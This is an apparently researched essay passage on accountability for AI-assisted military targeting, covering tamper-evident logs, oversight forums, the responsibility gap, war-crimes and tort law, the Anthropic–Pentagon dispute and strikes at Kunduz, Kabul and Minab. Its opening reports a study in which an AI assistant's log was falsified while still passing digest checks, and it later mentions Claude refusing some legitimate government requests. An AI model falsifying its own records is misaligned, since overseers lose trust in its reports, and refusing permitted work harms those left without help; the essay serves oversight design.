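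In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a chain of digests to the program that runs an AI coding assistant and writes its log, then made the program falsify the log while writing it. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Careful reading isn't an adequate substitute. In a test on 115 altered records, panels of three human readers identified 37 per cent of the alterations by majority vote. Dai and colleagues did much better by keeping a second log outside the program and comparing the two. They detected 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. These were software tasks rather than attacks, but an army could do the same by comparing the targeting log with its armourers' record of bombs loaded and unloaded. If an aircraft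 leaves with four bombs and returns with one, and the log shows two dropped, the inspector knows that a record is missing or wrong.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues formally that this second source is needed. Suppose an army claims that an officer approved every strike in March. If the inspector has the complete list of approvals, a single strike with no approval refutes the claim. To confirm the claim, she needs evidence that would reveal any strike missing from the army's log. If the approvals for one hour have disappeared, Zhao says she should report the claim as undecidable and treat the lost log as a separate failure.

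Zhao assumes that whoever keeps the second record is accurate and outside the audited team's control. That is reasonable in a company where another department runs the mail server. But armourers and targeting officers may answer to the same general, so evidence from outside the army is better. Kallenborn (2025) explains in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that recovered drones can contain flight logs, images and video. He also warns that military drones may encrypt their data or self-destruct, which denies the evidence to investigators as well as rival armies.

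Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, is therefore too optimistic when he writes that digests could ensure that a state hands over "correct and complete" information. The rest of his scheme does more to ensure this. A separate sealed device on the weapon would record each launch or shot, and inspectors would compare its records with those of the device at the operator's console. An army could still cheat by using a weapon it never declared. Altmann says that researchers need to study cheating systematically.

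### When deposits reveal an attack

Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief who stole the treaty organisation's database would find "only strings of gibberish". The digests would be unreadable, but their time stamps could still reveal military activity. Suppose an army deposits a digest after every attack and normally makes four attacks a day. If forty digests arrive between two and three in the morning, anyone watching the deposits can infer that an offensive has begun.

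The army can prevent this by depositing one digest every hour, on the hour, even when it has attacked nothing. An outsider would then see 24 deposits every day. At 32 bytes each, they total 768 bytes. Hourly deposits also reduce the time in which someone could change the log undetected from a day to an hour. *BioFirewall* recommends depositing the number of entries too, so that a shortened log can be detected, but depositing that number would reveal the tempo again. The army could instead make the number the last record in each hour's chain, so that the digest covers it without disclosing it.

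Gubrud and Altmann wanted the time stamps to show that a human command came before each shot, but fixed intervals weaken that evidence. With hourly deposits, the outside body can confirm only that the records of the command and the shot both existed by the end of the hour. Establishing their exact order still depends on the army's own clocks.

If a record is as short as "approved" or "rejected", a thief can calculate the digest of each word and see which one matches the record's digest. Adding a long random number to the record, and keeping that number secret until the inspection, prevents this.

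### Overseers who can't or won't act

None of this helps if the forum is unwilling to ask questions. The US president can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. Patel reported sweeping cuts to the staff and budgets of oversight offices later that year. She also notes that Congress may be reluctant to scrutinize AI when both parties see it as the key to competing with China. In Britain, the prime minister helps decide whether a committee may examine the government.

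Several forums that answer to different people are harder to capture than one. Patel suggests minimum staffing levels set by law and direct reporting lines from internal overseers to Congress. Deeks adds less obvious checks, such as allied governments, which have some knowledge of American systems and can withhold cooperation. She concedes that none of these provides comprehensive oversight. Patel is sceptical about technology companies in particular, because they are pushing the government to adopt AI. Outside deposits can preserve evidence until a more willing committee takes over, provided the law also forbids the army to delete the underlying records.

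Officials may also classify far more than security requires, because they are more likely to get into trouble for releasing a secret than for withholding a harmless fact. Engineers can make overclassification a little harder by designing logs that store the date of a secret satellite image, the time of approval and the rule in force in separate fields from the image, so that an inspector can ask for the release of those fields alone. If the image and its date are in a single file, an official will probably withhold both.

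Courts in the United States face an additional obstacle because the government can claim the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence from a lawsuit when disclosure would pose a reasonable danger to national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows of three civilians killed in the crash of an Air Force bomber had asked for the accident report, and the Air Force refused because the aircraft had been testing secret equipment. The Court upheld the refusal without requiring any judge to read the report. The report became public decades later, and it described poor maintenance and revealed very little about the equipment.

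A tamper-proof log would not have helped the widows, because nobody doubted that the report was genuine. They needed a judge to read it. A legislature could require judges to examine such evidence privately before accepting a claim of privilege, and to release any parts they can safely disclose. An inspector general could still read the file, because the privilege applies to litigation, but could not award the widows damages.

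### Telling people later

Many military secrets lose their value over time. A patrol's position may be useless to an enemy within days, while a flaw in a target-recognition model matters as long as the army uses the model, and an informant may need protection for life. Altmann expects that states could hand over their attack records after some months, probably not much more than a year. He points out that live monitoring of attacks would give enemies information they could use in combat. His proposal requires disclosure only to the treaty organisation, and he leaves open whether states would ever show the records to the public.

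Without a limit, a delay in releasing information can easily become permanent. A law could set a release date for each type of information in advance, and require an official who wants to postpone it to give written reasons and a new date. The Canadian rule for legislators is similar.

Public summaries can appear sooner. Without identifying a target, an army could publish how many nominations its reviewers rejected, how many planted errors they caught, and how many inquiries led to a change in the rules. An enemy may still learn something from these figures, so the army might publish them yearly and for all regions together. Patel warns that official explanations can be boilerplate, but she also cites an encouraging precedent. Congress required the government to review important opinions of the surveillance court for release, and the public has learned a good deal from the redacted versions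 about programmes that had been secret for years.

A yearly total does not help someone who wants to know why a bomb hit a particular house. In the invented case, the army could tell the families within a few months that it had relied on a nine-week-old image, that an inspector had found this unacceptable, and that the age limit for images was now fourteen days. An enemy would learn that the army sometimes used old images. The harm from this would be real but modest, and smaller once the rule had changed. The army could still withhold the image itself and the name of the satellite.

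Military secrecy can prevent families from knowing whom to ask about a relative's death. Santos (2015), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubted that the world would find out about some civilians killed by autonomous weapons, given the secrecy of the American drone programme. Where several air forces operate over the same town and none announces its strikes, a family may not know which government killed their relatives, and an inquiry in another country can finish without anyone telling them it took place.

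## Whether anyone can fairly be held responsible

An inspector may read every file and still find no one who deserves the blame, even if the families learn which government dropped the bomb. When the software mistook a bakery for a weapons store, for example, nobody had made an obvious mistake. Some philosophers expect AI to make such cases common. If they are right, inquiries with good records will often find that each person involved behaved reasonably.

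### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He started from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. The maker of a conventional machine can usually predict its behaviour and warn of the dangers in a manual. A machine that learns follows patterns that its makers did not write and its operators cannot inspect. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

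In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender, and asked who could be to blame. The combined argument runs roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a death only if that person could foresee it and control whether it happened.
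2. The programmers could do neither once the weapon was choosing its own targets, and they may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose badly.
3. The commander who launched it could do neither, because her orders did not determine which targets it chose.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible for the death.
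6. An army may fight only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
7. Therefore armies should not use such weapons.

Matthias argued only for the gap, while Sparrow added the moral claim about war and the conclusion that follows from it.

The requirement to foresee the death is the weakest part of the objection. A commander can often foresee that a weapon will make some mistakes, even if she can rarely foresee a particular one. Suppose testers find that a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 200 attacks, and she authorises 1,000 attacks. She should expect about five mistakes, and the chance of none is only 0.7 per cent. She can't say where the mistakes will happen, but she has decided to accept about five of them, and a forum can ask her to justify that decision.

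Sparrow anticipated something like this. Armies already hold commanders responsible for the risks of long-range artillery, but he thought this became less fair as weapons made more of their own choices. His point is convincing when nobody knows the error rate. If none of the test pictures showed a roof with water tanks, the figure of one in 200 can't be used to predict errors in a town full of them. The commander may still be at fault for using the weapon somewhere it was never tested, if she could have found that out. The argument then applies only to cases like the bakery, in which people tested carefully and still missed the flaw.

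### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven reply that people can control a machine without predicting or steering each of its actions. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they set two conditions for such control. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. "Tracing" requires that its actions lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and that others may hold her responsible for its effects.

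The software in the invented case, which relied on a nine-week-old image, fails both. The army had a strong reason not to bomb homes, but the building would have scored 91 whether or not families had moved in. A fourteen-day limit on images would have made the system respond to that reason a little better. The case fails on tracing because nobody understood both the model and the pace of the work. The designers didn't know that an officer would have sixty nominations an hour, and the officer didn't know that the image's date mattered. An army could fix that by training the officer and giving one person authority over both the interface and the workload.

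The conditions are useful because they turn a complaint about machines into a list of things to fix. They are less useful after someone has died, because showing that the system did not meet them explains why nobody was in control but does not establish who is responsible. The conditions also do not specify how much a person must understand. If she must be able to predict errors like the one about the water tanks, hardly anyone understands a learned model well enough. If a general understanding is enough, an army could comply by sending an officer on a one-day course.

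### Whether the gap is new

Other philosophers deny that AI creates any special responsibility gap. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that public authorities should regulate its design accordingly. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that the ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with AI. Ordinary warfare gives both views some support. A shell with a faulty fuse may fall short and kill a family even though everyone who made and fired it was careful, yet few people conclude that artillery creates a responsibility gap.

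This is a good answer to the claim that AI has created a new kind of blameless death, but AI could still make such deaths more common. A faulty fuse affects one shell, whereas every copy of a model makes the same error about water tanks. If forty buildings in the region have rooftop tanks, all forty are in danger until somebody notices the error.

However, a repeated mistake is also easier to foresee. After the first bakery, a commander who has read the inspector's findings can't say she had no way of foreseeing the second. The gap therefore shrinks with each incident, as long as the army investigates it and tells the people still using the model.

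### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could fill the gap by agreeing beforehand to accept responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does. This resembles the convention that a minister resigns over a serious failure by officials she has never met.

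Critics can fairly call it scapegoating if the army blames an officer for a death she could neither foresee nor prevent. Doing so might create a moral crumple zone higher up the ranks. Whether it does depends on which responsibilities the officer has accepted. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, even though she has done nothing wrong. Similarly, an officer can take on a duty to explain a weapon's mistakes, to resign over them, or to see that the victims receive compensation, but signing a form can't make her guilty of a killing.

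An officer's acceptance of responsibility for a weapon has to be genuine. It is fair to hold a general responsible if she has read the test results, can refuse to deploy the weapon and can withdraw it later. A captain whose superior tells her to sign for it at the start of each shift has not really agreed to anything.

### War crimes and commanders

The law requires a more culpable state of mind than the philosophers do. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. An honest mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the accused lacked that intent or knowledge. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required slightly less in the trial of Stanislav Galić (2003), where the judges held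 that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence could not.

The officer who approved the strike on the building full of families thought it was a weapons store. She was careless at worst, but if she had known that old images were often wrong and approved the strike anyway, a prosecutor might try to show recklessness.

Commanders can be guilty of crimes they did not order. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible if she knew or should have known that her forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, is narrower. It requires that a superior either knew this or actually had information that should have enabled her to conclude it.

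The "should have known" test concerns a commander's knowledge of crimes by her subordinates, so it does not cover a commander who merely sets a reckless pace. If the officer only made a mistake, there was no crime for the commander to discover. The same is true in the autonomous version of the case, where the munition selected the building, because a munition cannot commit a crime.

The test becomes relevant if officers start approving strikes on buildings that they know are homes. A commander who receives a weekly report of approvals based on old images, overridden warnings and complaints from the area will find it hard to claim that she could not have known. Engineers can therefore extend the test's reach slightly by making sure that commanders receive this evidence.

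Some lawyers want to extend command responsibility to cover negligence by commanders, buyers and designers. Crootof thinks this is misguided because it could damage the legitimacy of international criminal law and would still leave many accidental deaths uncovered. Her objection is weaker against ordinary military discipline. American military law, for example, already punishes neglect of duty without treating a careless officer as a war criminal. But the duty must be clear, so an army that tells its officers to use "recent" images will struggle to discipline anyone for using an old one.

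### The state's responsibility

A state can be responsible even when every individual is innocent. Additional Protocol I makes each party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. A state cannot avoid this responsibility by showing that a soldier exceeded her orders.

Someone still has to show that the state broke a rule. Relying on a nine-week-old picture when newer evidence was available probably breached the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, so the state would be responsible for the eleven deaths. In the bakery case, however, the army checked the target properly and was wrong. If it did everything feasible, it broke no rule and owes nothing.

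| Who was involved in the attack on the families | War crime? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The officer who approved the target | No, because she thought it was a weapons store | Discipline for neglect, if her duty was clear |
| The commander who set the pace | No, because no subordinate committed a crime | Discipline or removal from command |
| The official who accepted the interface | No | Perhaps a bad performance review |
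| The designers | No | A lawsuit against their company, if a court allows one |
| The state | International criminal courts do not try states | Responsibility for failing to verify the target |

The families may get nothing even from the state. A government normally brings this kind of claim against another government, and victims who sue on their own often fail. In 2016, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims by relatives of people killed in a 2009 air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan. It held, among other things, that German law on state liability did not cover the army's combat missions abroad.

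### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, such as injuring someone by careless driving. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Crootof proposed a similar category for armed conflict. A state would be liable for serious violations of international humanitarian law by an autonomous weapon, even if no person had the intent that a war crime requires. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the idea to all weapons and to lawful attacks. The 2016 proposal would help the families in the building if the violation was serious enough, but only the 2022 one would clearly cover the bakery.

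Crootof defends the broader version by pointing out that soldiers knowingly take on the risk of accidents in war, while civilians do not. She also worries that AI may increase lawful harm to civilians. A system can make each attack more accurate and still kill more people in total if it finds many more targets.

There is a partial precedent for a state paying compensation without first finding a guilty person. In 1996, the United States agreed, without admitting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million for the families of Iranians who died when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. But the payment came more than seven years after the deaths, and only because Iran had taken the United States to the International Court of Justice.

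Liability could also encourage states to take more care, if the payments are large enough. Suppose an army's mistaken attacks kill 200 civilians a year, and newer images would prevent half of those deaths at a cost of 5 million dollars. If the state has to pay 100,000 dollars for each death, the images save it 10 million, which is more than they cost. At 5,000 dollars for each death, they save only half a million. The army ought to buy the images in either case, but only the larger payments make them worth buying on financial grounds.

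A rich state could treat payments as the price of killing civilians, which is a reason to keep criminal law alongside war torts, as Crootof does. It is less clear how the scheme would come about, because the states that carry out the most air strikes have the least reason to join. A state that must pay for every civilian death also has a stronger motive to deny that the bomb was its own. But officers might speak more openly to an inquiry if compensation did not imply that one of them was to blame.

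### Responsibility over a system's life

War torts would establish who must compensate victims' families, but the army would still need to know which decision to correct. Many of the relevant decisions come years before an attack. Developers choose the training images, integrators connect the model to a screen and a database, testers decide what counts as a pass, and a commander decides where to use the system.

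None of these people knows everything that matters. The developer may know that her training pictures contain no rooftop water tanks, but she doesn't know where the army will use the model. The commander knows that the town is full of these water tanks, but not that the pictures lacked them. Lifecycle responsibility gives each person a duty she can carry out while she has the system. The developer has to record what the training data lack, the tester has to check the model on the kind of terrain where the army plans to use it, and the commander has to read the developer's record and the test results before she deploys it. If someone doesn't pass the information on, the forum can find out where it stopped.

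Each person is held responsible for their own duty rather than for a small share of the blame for a death, which might be too little to matter. A tester who skipped the desert pictures has failed completely at her own job, whatever anyone else did. Such duties are not always legal ones. According to Crootof, DARPA's programme managers have enormous discretion over which military technologies the agency develops and how, yet none is legally liable for these choices. She thinks none should be, but she wants them to feel morally accountable. Moral accountability alone is reasonable for someone who funded basic research ten years before an attack, but much less so for the person who signed off the final test.

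Australia has adopted both ideas in outline. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) applies to every stage of a system's life. According to the department's summary web page, *Artificial intelligence*, the policy's risk-based approach will "preserve individual accountability for AI-enabled decisions and outcomes". In practice, this calls for each important decision to have an accountable officer, a named person who has to explain it.

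Naming a responsible person is not much use without a standard to judge them by. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, complains that the policy sets out principles but does not yet define what a commander must do when software recommends a target. It describes a strike in which an ally's model has proposed the target with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds, and the legal officer beside him has thirty. He asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, and has to make up a procedure on the spot.

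If that strike had gone wrong, the person responsible under Australian law would have been a commander who had neither built nor reviewed the model and couldn't fully audit it. The article proposes modest remedies. The operator would read out the recommendation, its score, the model's identity and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one aloud. A second officer would have to approve riskier strikes. It also recommends that Australia consider a new legal review whenever engineers retrain or replace the model. These measures would make it fairer to hold the commander responsible, although reading out the source of the data helps only if someone in the room knows whether that source is reliable.

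### When the supplier can be sued

In the United States, a company that supplies military equipment has a special defence against lawsuits. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Supreme Court case about a Marine helicopter co-pilot, David Boyle, who survived a crash into the sea but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

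- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that the government must be free to make trade-offs, such as accepting more danger for better performance. If juries could punish suppliers for designs the government had chosen, suppliers would raise their prices or refuse the work.

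The test is easier to apply to an escape hatch than to a learned model. Suppose the army specifies that a model must be right about 95 per cent of a set of test pictures, and the supplier delivers one that meets this standard but mistakes water tanks for rocket launchers. The supplier could say that the government approved a 5 per cent error rate and got what it ordered. The families' lawyer could reply that the government approved only the score, so the specifications were not precise about the flaw that caused the deaths. Both arguments seem reasonable.

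The duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a company that never tests its model on rooftop tanks has nothing to disclose. The army can largely remove the advantage of not testing by writing the tests into the contract and demanding all the results, including the bad ones.

Foreign civilians face a further obstacle. Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner also sued companies that had supplied the Vincennes's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected their claims, holding that American law imposes no duty of care towards people against whom the military directs force in combat. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends to contractors. If it applies, the families' claims fail before any argument about specifications.

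### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier may want to prevent uses it considers dangerous, as well as warn about them. This led to a dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them by technical means or see what the Pentagon asked the model.

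In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace the limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given what a mistake could do, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

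The Pentagon held that the law and the government should decide how the armed forces fight. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that the company had proposed that officials call it in real time to request an exception to a limit. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policy.

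On 27 February, the day before the strikes on Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. Judge Rita Lin also held that Hegseth had misused a procurement law about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful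 military uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the statute in that case covers manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary, so the majority did not need to find hostile intent. The judges wrote that the issue was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"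 as a supply chain risk.

The courts also emphasised different facts about the technology. Judge Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. The appeals court was concerned about the earlier stage, when the company trains the model and can build restrictions into it. Both descriptions can be accurate. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and that the government had not explained in its record why those tests would miss a hidden restriction.

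As of late November 2026, both rulings have practical effect. Judge Lin's injunction blocks the broader designation, while the Pentagon may still exclude Claude from its own contracts. Mondaq advises contractors that they have to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed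 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably grant a rehearing, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Should a supplier set limits?

Suppliers often know more than the buyer about how their models fail, which is the best argument for letting them set limits. The best argument against it is that a company answers to its owners, while a defence secretary answers to a president and, in theory, to Congress. Commanders would also struggle to plan operations if every supplier had its own rules about what they may do.

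Much depends on how the limit works. If it is in a contract, the government can read the terms before signing and buy something else if it objects, so the decision stays with officials. A restriction trained into a model is more troubling, because an officer may discover it in the middle of an operation. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A public health agency may be able to wait for a fix, but a crew with a missile coming towards it can't. Suppliers should therefore disclose such restrictions, and armies should test for them. Having to phone a company for permission during an operation would be the hardest arrangement to defend.

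Civilians shouldn't rely much on suppliers' limits. If one company refuses to support autonomous killing, another may accept "all lawful uses", and a company can change its policy at any time. Limits that matter to the public should therefore be set in law.

A supplier's objection can still help a forum assign responsibility later. Amodei told the Pentagon in writing that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons on its own. If officials still used it that way and it killed civilians, they could not say they hadn't been warned. They might have had good reasons to disagree, such as better test results, which the forum could ask to see.

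### What needs new law

Design can help most with responsibility gaps that come from ignorance. What a person knew matters in both disciplinary and criminal law, and an army can keep people better informed, for example by sending a supplier's warnings to the general who accepts the system. If she accepts it despite the warnings, it is fairer to hold her responsible. Design can also match duties to authority, so that the officer who answers for the pace of attacks is the one who can reduce it.

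No interface can create a legal claim for someone who doesn't have one. If everyone involved in the bakery case acted properly, better records will confirm that the state owes nothing under the present rules. A statute or treaty would have to require the state to pay without proof of fault, give the families a forum for their claims, and specify how the supplier's immunity applies to flaws that nobody specified. Under a war-torts law, the families would have to prove only whose bomb it was, not why the model misclassified water tanks as rocket launchers.

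## Records without consequences

Critics say that armed forces often have good evidence of who did what but impose little or no penalty, so engineers who improve the evidence are working on the wrong problem. This objection has some support. In 2021, Azmat Khan of The New York Times obtained the Pentagon's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in its air war against Islamic State. None included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action.

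However, people can be held accountable without being punished. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and a fair inquiry may conclude that nobody deserves punishment. The critics have a stronger case when investigators find serious errors and no action follows, or when officials keep the findings from people who could act on them.

### Two strikes in Afghanistan

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing at least 42 people. MSF had given the hospital's coordinates to American forces, and it was on their no-strike list. The aircraft's sensors had directed the crew to an empty field, so they looked for a building that matched a spoken description and picked the wrong one.

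A team led by an Army general had very good evidence from the aircraft's recordings and interviews with more than 65 witnesses. It found that the crew had sent the building's coordinates to headquarters about a minute before firing, and that nobody there noticed the coordinates were on the no-strike list. Software could have made that comparison in well under a second, so better design might have saved the hospital.

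Central Command published a redacted report in April 2016. The investigators concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that nobody had known the building was a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative penalties such as reprimands or removal from command, and nobody faced criminal charges. The United States paid families $6,000 for each death. MSF said the penalties were too light for the destruction and wanted an inquiry by an international fact-finding commission, which could not begin without the consent of the American and Afghan governments.

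In Kabul on 29 August 2021, drone operators followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. A missile strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first called the strike "righteous". Central Command admitted the mistake only after The New York Times reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security cameras and interviews.

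The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then interviewed 29 people and studied the drone's video, in which a child was visible about two minutes before the launch. He found confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law and no negligence. He left discipline to the commanders, who recommended none, and the defence secretary accepted their advice. The Pentagon offered the relatives condolence payments.

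The inquiries into Kunduz and Kabul both had enough evidence. Kunduz led to consequences, but the institution that made the mistake chose them. In the Kabul case, an investigator from outside the strike's chain of command established the facts, and then that chain of command decided on penalties.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of a primary school in the southern city of Minab, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Most accounts put the dead at between 150 and 175:

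- Drop Site News, a news outlet that interviewed witnesses, counted at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, as WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reported.
- Bloomberg gave more than 150, including at least 123 children, in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.
- Iran's state broadcaster gave 168 in Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026).
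- Iranian authorities gave 175, including 168 schoolgirls, according to Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*.

In one Iranian figure 168 is the total, and in the other it is the number of schoolgirls, so somebody may have confused the two. The lower count also depends on whom it includes. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, listed the 156 dead as the children and teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a teacher's unborn child, according to the Iranian Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*.

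The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercially available satellite images showed walls separating it from the base by 2017, and painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. NDTV, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, says that American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old image that did not show the school. That report is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, and only the full investigation could resolve the discrepancy.

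AI's role is less certain. The military used Palantir's Maven system to process intelligence and plan strikes. Bloomberg's sources say that investigators found over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. But as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out, the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently chose to attack the school, and much of the story rests on officials' accounts of an unpublished inquiry. Palantir, which has an obvious interest in denying responsibility, says that it is not responsible for gaps in the source data and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. Still, the database was wrong before Maven processed it, and planners working by hand could have made the same mistake. AI may have contributed by letting them prepare so many targets that nobody looked closely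 at this one, but that remains a hypothesis.

President Trump initially blamed Iran for the school strike, without evidence. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible. An independent investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to CNN reporting cited in the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October, officials were telling Bloomberg that the inquiry had been all but complete for months and that Defense Secretary Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on.

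The elections have passed, and no report appears to have come out by early December. As of WBOI's October programme, the Pentagon had announced no compensation. According to Mehr, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime, although a criminal court would still need proof of what the people involved knew or intended. Massie has introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth, partly over Minab.

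Minab is therefore the critics' best case. The Pentagon seems to have known within hours that its own forces were responsible, and nine months later it had not explained itself in public. A system designed differently, for instance to send the analysts' notes to the targeting database, could have prevented the strike, but it could not have made anyone publish the report.

### Who chose the gap?

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter from the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a US defence institute, Filler argues that any accountability gap that comes with AI is "a result of deliberate or negligent institutional choice". He thinks the danger is that leaders will use machine output as "moral insulation". When a confidence score and a validation procedure stand between a commander and a killing, she can feel that the system authorised it and that it is not really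 her own act. Senior leaders can then plead that they lacked knowledge or control, which pushes the blame down towards the operators, who become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Filler does not think a log amounts to accountability, but he thinks AI could improve the evidence, because a system can record the options it rejected, which a frightened human rarely does. His model of accountability is the Navy captain who loses her command after a negligent collision even though she was asleep in her cabin. He believes leaders should lose their posts when they fail to build organisations that act responsibly without constant supervision.

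The comparison with the captain works because an admiral above her can relieve her and usually wants to. It helps less when the people at the top of the institution made the choice. Filler's word "any" is also too strong, because in the bakery case everyone had been careful. The state could choose to compensate the families, but it neither chose the error nor negligently allowed it.

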